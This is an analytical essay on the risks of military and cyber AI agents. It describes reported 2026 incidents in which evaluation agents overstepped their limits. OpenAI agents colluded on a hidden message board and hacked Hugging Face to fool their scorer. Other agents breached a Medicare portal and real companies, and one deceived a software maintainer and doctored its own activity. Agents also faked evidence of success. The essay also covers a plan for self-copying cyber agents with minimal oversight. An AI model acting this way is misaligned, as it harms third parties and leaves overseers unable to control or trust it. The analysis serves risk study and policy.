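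Good behaviour in a simulation cannot prove that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with the inspection of nuclear missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement reveals in advance whether a model will cause serious harm.

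A closer test of how a rival interprets an unauthorised act would have groups of experienced officials play the state that is attacked. Half of the groups could face a strike that the other side had ordered, and the other half an identical strike by an agent that had exceeded its mandate. The researchers could then count how many groups asked for an explanation before retaliating, and how many believed the explanation they received.

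## The 2026 incidents in real networks and military operations

Between April and July 2026, AI agents took action against real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were training or testing these agents, and none was a state's weapon. That spring, American forces also reportedly prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, but that case did not involve an autonomous agent.

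Most of the evidence on the agents comes from the organisations that ran them. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches by three of its models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the Institute's own tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

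| Case | Assigned task | Unauthorised step | Time to discovery | What ended it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Break into test software through one specified weakness | Attacked Hugging Face for clues about the test's scoring | Hugging Face cut off access after two days; OpenAI recognised its agents' role after nine | Many agents stopped on 12 July for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July | Administrator control of some internal systems; theft of four private code repositories |
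| OpenAI agent and Medicare, June | Research medical spending | Broke into a government statistics portal | Up to 54 days | No intervention reported | Access to non-public files; no evidence of access to patient records |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Find hidden data at a fictional company | Broke into a real company with the same name | Anthropic found all three of its cases on 24 July; the earliest dated from April | No intervention reported | Theft of credentials; access to several hundred rows of company data |
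| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Find hidden data at another fictional company | Published malicious software on the real internet | Same review | The website's security systems removed the software after about an hour | Software ran on 15 systems; theft and use of a security company's credentials |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Find hidden data on a fictional target | Broke into a real company's application | Same review | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real | One compromised application |
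| AISI's test agents, July | Solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network | Took 19 actions against real people and organisations | Up to three days | AISI stopped all runs within about an hour of the alert | No real-world harm found |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended.

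OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records of about 1,300 agents for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, had looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

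Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without solving the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. So hundreds looked for a way to fool the scorer, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI never checked the records this way, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flag.

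According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research and because they generally tended to help one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments, sometimes after a "recruiter" pressured them to do it for the others' sake. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

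This was an unauthorised step that served the assigned goal, if that goal was a passing score, but it did not help OpenAI measure how well the agents could hack. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of their communication system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning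 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Once the attack began, people had little time to react. OpenAI reports that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on a single part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator control across several groups of machines.

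The attack then weakened greatly, and nobody has explained why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role in the attack until eight days later, so it is very unlikely to have stopped them because of it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

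Stopping these agents did not remove the stored access keys left from their activity. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the keys and used them to regain administrator control of one of OpenAI's own systems. Other agents broke further into the company's network that day, triggering an alert that finally led OpenAI to investigate.

METR's account has some weaknesses. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had powered some of the attackers. The investigators found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's report confirms the main events.

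### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had already broken into a government website. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had looked at patient records, deleted anything or set up lasting access. The harm was slight, but when one organisation's defences kept the agent out, it chose another target, which the Patriot missile system and WannaCry could not do. The request to research medical spending clearly did not authorise it to break into a government server.

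Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed the warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

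### Exercises that reached real targets

Each of Anthropic's three cases started with instructions that falsely described everything as a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look.

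The models therefore began these attacks by mistake, believing the targets were part of the exercise. The cases differ in how the models responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In each run, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

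Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped once it worked out that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped, but warns against concluding much from comparing three different incidents. Operational failure is a reasonable explanation for the first steps in each case, but a weaker one for Opus 4.7, which carried on despite evidence that it was attacking real people's property.

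AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed such instructions. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so in a number of runs the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed within the intended scope. In other runs, however, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

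The behaviour varied greatly between models. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's decision may account for several of the nine.

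These rates are far higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic found 6 breaches in 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Part of the difference is that Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into an organisation, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's exercises were also particularly hard, and more than a third of its runs used Mythos 5. Neither organisation's results are a good estimate of how often an agent would exceed its limits in ordinary work.

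### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that in the spring of 2026 a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The sources said US forces were preparing to board the ship before anyone found the mistake. The four may have relied on the same second-hand account, and outsiders cannot check what they said.

If the report is correct, no machine exceeded a mandate. The chatbot produced a false statement but did not act on it. People passed the statement on as intelligence, others prepared to board the ship, and people also caught the mistake. The case is therefore closer to VRYAN, the Soviet program whose assessments contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, than to the attack on Hugging Face.

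Such a mistake can still be more dangerous in one respect than a stray shot from a drone. After a stray shot, the government responsible can say it never ordered the attack, and its rival might believe it. If American sailors had boarded the ship, they would have been following orders, and Washington would have defended the boarding until somebody inspected the cargo. China would have correctly seen the boarding as deliberate, so that step in the chain from a small error to a nuclear war would have had a probability of 100%, although the chances of armed retaliation and of nuclear use might still have been very small.

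The mistake could also have been hard to spot. In 1980, the false missiles on American warning screens followed no sensible pattern, which helped officers recognise the fault. But a false claim that a ship is carrying weapons parts is plausible, and a chatbot can present it as fluently as a true one.

Human control arguably worked, because someone found the error before anyone boarded the ship, but several people had already accepted the chatbot's claim by the time the forces began to prepare. Whether it really worked depends largely on how the error was found. A required check would probably catch the next such error too, but somebody happening to have doubts might not happen again.

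### Small damage and late discovery

On a reassuring reading, the network incidents did little harm. The copied files, stolen credentials and repair work were minor compared with the harm WannaCry did. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, as Fortune (2026) reported. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some of them waited, and one told the others that the route was closed.

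The test conditions also made these incidents more likely, because many of the tasks were impossible and the testers had turned off the safeguards that commercial users get. OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses for its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic thinks its commercial safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

The damage may have been small more because of the agents' goals than because of limits on what they could do. They were looking for information to help them pass a test or finish their research. Yet at Hugging Face they had gained the ability to change private source code, and they proposed one change before someone closed the request. An agent with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more harm.

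People stopped only some of the agents. AISI's staff and Hugging Face intervened, but a website's security systems removed Mythos 5's software, and Anthropic's research model stopped by itself. Nobody is known to have intervened in the Medicare breach or in the four runs of Opus 4.7. The two affected companies that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. AISI warned that in several of its own cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

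The safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered the defenders at Hugging Face by failing to distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. A hospital or power company might lose time in the same way during a faster attack.

Other incidents may still be unknown. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Governments keep their cyber operations far more secret than companies do,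 so the public would probably learn even less if a state's agent exceeded its mandate.

### What carries over to military agents

A state would have good reason to build an agent much like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It would want the agent to keep trying against a well-defended target and to work with other agents. It would also have to remove safeguards against hacking. Some of its orders would prove impossible to carry out by the permitted methods, as many of the ExploitGym tasks were. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra also often attacked outside targets when the permitted routes failed.

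But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, with nobody following what each one did. A cyber command might deploy only a few, with a team watching them, which would leave far fewer opportunities for something to go wrong. It might also isolate them from one another. The attackers at Hugging Face relied heavily on cooperation, so a single agent with the same abilities would probably have achieved less.

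The targets would matter even more. OpenAI's agents were looking for information and had no tools for damaging machinery, whereas a military agent might already have the means to cut off a city's electricity.

OpenAI could also shut its agents down because their models ran on its own computers, and by 23 July it had shut down the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself out of the test. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how hard it would be to stop a military agent that had installed copies of itself on other countries' machines.

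Armed forces could make a mistake similar to Anthropic's. They rehearse attacks on simulated networks, and an agent in such an exercise would have orders to attack everything it could find. If someone had accidentally connected the exercise to the internet, the agent might attack a real power company as if it were part of the simulation. The opposite confusion occurred in 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system.

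An agent might also mislead its own commanders. METR found faked activity in about 7% of the records it examined, though only in small and obvious tests. The agents had faked it to make it look as though they had beaten their targets by the permitted route. A military agent that failed to disable an enemy radar might similarly fake evidence that it had succeeded, and its commanders could then send aircraft into range of a working air defence system.

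The clearest warning for governments may be how long it took to identify the attacker. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

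If the agents had breached a rival state's air defence command during a crisis, the rival would, on the sixth day, have accused the government that launched them. The government would have denied it in good faith, then discovered four days later that the accusation was true. It would then have had to persuade the rival that the attack was an accident and that its denial had been honest. METR had the records of about 1,300 agents to help it understand what had happened, but a government would be reluctant to hand over such records because they would reveal how its cyber weapons worked.

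## Capabilities and deployment choices that would decide the question

The agents of 2026 did little damage, so their record does not show the worst an agent could do. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked for an upper limit on the damage an AI could do in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried, and did not consider whether one would try.

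### What extinction would require

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill every human. They did not count disasters that left survivors, even if society collapsed.

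The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive. Humanity is too widely dispersed to target, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Disease came closer, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the researchers could not rule this out. They considered one climate scenario a true extinction threat. A few hundred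 million tonnes of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable, but the researchers could not say what part AI would play in making the gases.

In every scenario, the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people long enough to succeed, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An agent that exceeds its mandate is usually pursuing some ordinary military goal, so the study is good reason to think such an agent would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

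This reassurance is limited because the team examined only three means of killing people, and a more capable AI might find others. An AI that first gained lasting control over governments would also not have to kill everyone at once. The study did not test for a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which is also an existential catastrophe. The researchers warn that the survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

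A global catastrophe requires far less. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, and most of RAND's requirements then become unnecessary:

| Required for extinction, according to RAND | Required for ten million deaths? |
|---|---|
| The goal of killing everyone | No. An error is enough if it starts a large war |
| Control over key physical systems | No, if people launch the weapons themselves |
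| The ability to persuade or deceive people | No. An honest mistake works too if people believe it |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | No for a war. A cyber agent would have to survive attempts to remove it |

RAND describes three routes to nuclear use: a government might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might mislead the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control through computer networks. An AI could mislead decision-makers with political messages or, as The Sociable notes, manipulated technical data. A leader would be in the same position whether a warning system reported a nonexistent attack by mistake or deliberately.

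### Capabilities that would change the answer

An agent that can plan only familiar tasks will eventually get stuck, which limits how far its harm can spread. Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on Irregular's expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn. Those challenges test breaking into computers, but to cause a long blackout, an agent would also have to understand a power company's equipment well enough to damage it, and that equipment varies between companies. Researchers could test this ability by giving agents a simulated power company with controllers they had never encountered. The case that harm would stay local would become stronger if newer models kept failing, and much weaker if they routinely caused damage that took months to repair.

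Planning also means foreseeing consequences. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, says that armies trust a 19-year-old marine with live rounds partly because the marine knows enough about the world to recognise what he probably shouldn't do. Marcellino thinks current public AI lacks that knowledge. An agent very good at getting round obstacles but poor at foreseeing consequences may be more dangerous than one bad at both.

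The ability that most clearly separates the two views is self-copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports agents copying themselves only to easy, undefended targets. The strongest evidence for global harm would be an agent that installed its own model on well-protected company networks faster than defenders removed the copies. If agents could break into such networks but not run copies there, their operators could still stop them by switching off the original.

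The hardware that each copy needs may matter even more. The most successful small model in that study has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they would still need 13.5 gigabytes of memory, more than most tablets and many laptops can spare. If hacking requires a model of this size, it can spread to relatively few machines. But small models are improving quickly. An older Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters took full control of the target in 36% of runs, and its successor of the same size did so in 81%. If a model that ran on ordinary office computers became equally capable, it would have far more potential hosts, and cloud companies could not stop it by checking their customers.

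An agent's chance of surviving removal depends partly on how many copies it has. If it has 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, they would miss about ten on average, and their chance of finding them all is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.99% per copy, they would find them all about 90% of the time. Surviving copies can start a new outbreak only if they still have a way into other machines, so an exercise should continue for weeks after the first clean-up. Outbreaks that kept restarting would support the case for global harm, while the case for local harm would be stronger if they ended once defenders had closed the agent's routes. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

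An agent with all these abilities would still stay within its mandate if it reliably respected its limits. Even a low rate of breaches adds up when agents do a lot of work. Anthropic found about one breach per 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a cyber command whose agents carried out a million tasks a year would have about 43 breaches, nearly one a week. The most informative figure would be the breach rate after the permitted routes have failed and an officer has refused permission to try others. If that rate fell with each new model while hacking ability rose, states could use more capable agents with less risk. The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with older models suggested the opposite trend, although most of those tests did not state the limits explicitly.

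### What the US Army wants and what it has

The US Army's plans provide unusually detailed evidence of how a government intends to use these abilities. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, which would use AI agents mainly to attack adversaries' computer systems.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes a scenario that companies saw in June 2026, in which someone loads an agent onto a laptop. The agent then finds other targets on the network by itself and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. The Army wants the agents to report back as little as possible, hide any messages they must send, and erase themselves when they finish. According to the project page, the agent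 "must operate with minimal human oversight". It may disable its target temporarily or permanently, or delete it.

The plan includes some limits. Operators can set triggers that determine what the agents attack and where, and an agent that reliably erased itself would stop doing harm. But Army Cyber Command, which runs the programme, did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. The Army received 65 proposals and narrowed them to five. It chose one on 8 October with a view to a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, which cites Gizmodo. Nobody has confirmed that a working tool exists. An iPad cannot run a large model, so the copies would need either a small model or instructions from another machine. A small model may not be good enough.

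Army Cyber Command, by contrast, says that people supervise its existing agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that it had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In October he said that a human was still in the loop for all of their work, MeriTalk reported. The agents take on roles such as data engineer and network analyst, and people check their work daily and retrain them if necessary.

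Both accounts can be true, because the current agents have worked in an isolated test environment and on the Army's own network, while ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan for a weapon. Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed, according to The Vanguard USA. That is encouraging, but it is the commander's own assessment of about six months of closely supervised work, and he intends to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents prove reliable. Daily checks would be too slow to catch some failures, since OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of machines at Hugging Face.

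The Army is already paying for more autonomy in network defence. Under Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology will develop a system to protect the Army's networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The system is supposed to respond to attacks by itself within limits that people have set. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. That figure does not measure how many harmless events the platform mistakes for attacks, which matters more once software acts on the results.

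Department-wide policy also favours speed. On 12 January 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, covers agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to attacking a target. *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army press release on EIN Presswire, describes the strategy as an order to eliminate bureaucratic blockers and bring AI into all domains. Those blockers may include both pointless paperwork and the tests that would show whether an agent stays within its mandate. Four months earlier, CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a review for the department, had listed operational control among the challenges of using agents.

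### Choices that widen or limit the harm

An agent's route can be as dangerous as its target. Tom's Hardware reported that Hyrum Anderson, who runs the security company Abundant, asked whether an ECHOTRIBBLE agent might pass through an American water utility because an adversary was using the utility's computers, and "take that down too". Operators can prevent this by giving the agent a list of permitted addresses and using separate software to block all others. That is harder in an unfamiliar network, where nobody knows all the addresses in advance.

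States may also want agents in civilian networks. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI tools to find weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict in China's power grids and utilities, according to *FT*, a Russian-language summary on Mail.ru. An agent with access to a power grid could do far more harm by exceeding its mandate than one with access only to a military mail server, even if both ran on the same model.

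Letting an agent copy itself is much riskier when it rarely contacts its operators. If every copy makes another every 12 hours, one agent becomes four after a day and 16,384 after a week. A government that cancels the mission on the first day would have to recall only four agents if they check for new orders daily, but more than 16,000 if they check weekly. Each check may reveal the agent to the enemy, so a commander who wants secrecy will prefer fewer checks, and an agent on a network with no outside connection may be unable to check at all.

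A state can set limits that work even when it has no contact with its agents. It could allow each agent to make two copies and stop the process after three generations, for a total of 15 agents (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). It could also give every copy an expiry date, as Stuxnet's makers did. The software that enforces these limits has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can rewrite its own program can remove them. If copies erased themselves on expiry, they would also destroy records that a government might need to find out what its agent had done, or to persuade a rival that an attack was an accident.

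Human approval takes time and staff. If a group of agents makes 2,000 requests a day and an officer needs three minutes per request, the work takes 100 hours, or about thirteen officers on eight-hour shifts. With only three officers, most requests would have to wait or go through unread. It might be better to let agents take steps that are easy to reverse without approval, such as disconnecting one of the Army's own laptops, and to require approval for deleting data or damaging equipment. But whether the effects of a disconnection are easy to reverse depends on the machine, since disconnecting a radar for ten minutes during a crisis could be disastrous.

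Near nuclear forces, the main choice is whether to keep warning and command systems on separate networks that an agent cannot reach.

Using the same model across many forces involves a trade-off. Suppose ten commands use ten different models, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain event. There is about a 10% chance that at least one command gets it wrong, but almost no chance that they all do. If all ten use the same model and see the same data, the chance of any error falls to about 1%, but all ten would make the same mistake, so none would notice it. Ten different models are safer for avoiding a catastrophe, provided that the commands compare their conclusions before acting.

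American practice is mixed. US Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models from any supplier or country, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). But the Pentagon also encourages units to share tools. An agent that one of its teams built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and the team enlisted the officers involved to spread its use, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Sharing an agent widely would also spread any fault in it.

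### Which rules cover cyber agents

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE because its 2023 text excludes cyberspace capabilities. The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A drone that selects its own targets may therefore need two high-level reviews that the directive does not require for a cyber agent that copies itself. The law of war and the normal approval process for cyber operations still apply, but they do not specifically address software that chooses its own methods. Extending the directive to such agents would be a simple way to close the gap, and the Pentagon could do so in the current revision.

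The United States plans to use AI agents for attack as well as defence. According to Just Security, its national cyber strategy calls for adopting agentic AI for network "defense and disruption". Just Security also describes a spying operation, which Anthropic discovered in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80% to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and the model sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work.

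In a 2018 position paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the features of weapons it considered unacceptable, including full autonomy, no means of stopping the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. An out-of-control cyber agent could have all three. But the list also includes lethality, so China could argue that these criteria do not cover software that only damages computers.

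Russia has argued in the same talks that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. There is little public evidence of Russian AI agents. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. The program used a language model on Hugging Face's service to write commands for stealing files. People had written its prompts in advance, so it was much simpler than an agent that plans an attack. Hugging Face could also have cut off its access to the model.

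Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, said in 2023 that its work should be accountable, precise and calibrated. An agent that spread beyond its target would be neither precise nor calibrated. But these principles are broad, and it is unclear how the force would apply them to an agent that copies itself. There is too little public evidence to show whether any of the three countries has a programme like ECHOTRIBBLE, and each would have good reason to keep one secret.

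### Three systems compared

Three examples are a ship's missile defence, a cyber agent of the kind the Army describes, and an assistant that summarises warning data for officers in a nuclear command centre. The ship's system and the assistant are typical of their kind rather than particular products.

| Factor | Ship's missile defence | Self-copying cyber agent | Warning-data assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
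| Planning | Follows fixed rules | Chooses its own route and methods | Chooses what to include and how to word it |
| Copying | Cannot copy itself | Has permission to copy itself | Has no need or permission to |
| Civilian reach | Aircraft and ships within range | Any network it can enter | None directly |
| Contact with operators | Crew on board | As little as possible | Constant |
| Time for a human decision | Seconds | Potentially days, if anyone is watching | Minutes |
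| Nuclear link | Only if a nuclear-armed rival is nearby | Possible through shared networks | Direct link to the people who assess an attack |
| Shared software | Many ships may use it | All copies share the same flaws | Several command posts may use it |

The missile defence can kill hundreds of people directly. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew decided to fire, but an automatic system that mistook an airliner for a missile could do the same. The ship's supply of missiles, which better planning software would not increase, limits the direct harm, and the crew could stop the system after the first shots. Far greater harm would come through the other side's response. Iran did not openly retaliate with force in 1988, and it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month. A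 nuclear-armed country that lost an aircraft during a crisis might react differently, so the most valuable precaution is to keep the system out of automatic mode near a rival's forces unless an attack is under way.

The cyber agent could cause great harm in the widest range of ways. It could spread through civilian networks and keep interrupting essential services, or stray into a network that a rival also uses for its nuclear forces. Its government could greatly reduce both dangers without changing the model, for example by limiting the agent to 15 copies on listed military addresses, all set to expire after two weeks. If these limits held, a mistake could still disable those military systems and provoke the rival, but the agent could not cause months of blackouts around the world. With unlimited copying, no expiry date and access to any network, the same mistake could have much larger effects.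 Even then, unless it triggered a war, the agent would be more likely to cause ten trillion dollars of damage than ten million deaths.

The assistant has the shortest route to a global catastrophe, even though it cannot fire a weapon or enter a foreign network. If it assesses 100 unusual events a year, roughly the number that led to conferences at NORAD around 1980, and wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 assessments, it will raise a false alarm about once a decade. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, only about 1% of its reports of an attack will be true. An officer who knows that the assistant is right 99.9% of the time could easily assume that such a report is almost certainly true.

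A separate radar system that wrongly agreed once in 100 times would reduce the false alarms to about one in 1,000 years. But the reduction holds only if the radar data reaches the officers independently. If the same assistant also summarises the radar data, it may repeat its first mistake and present it as confirmation. More accurate summaries would help, but a direct view of each sensor's data would protect the officers even when the assistant was wrong.
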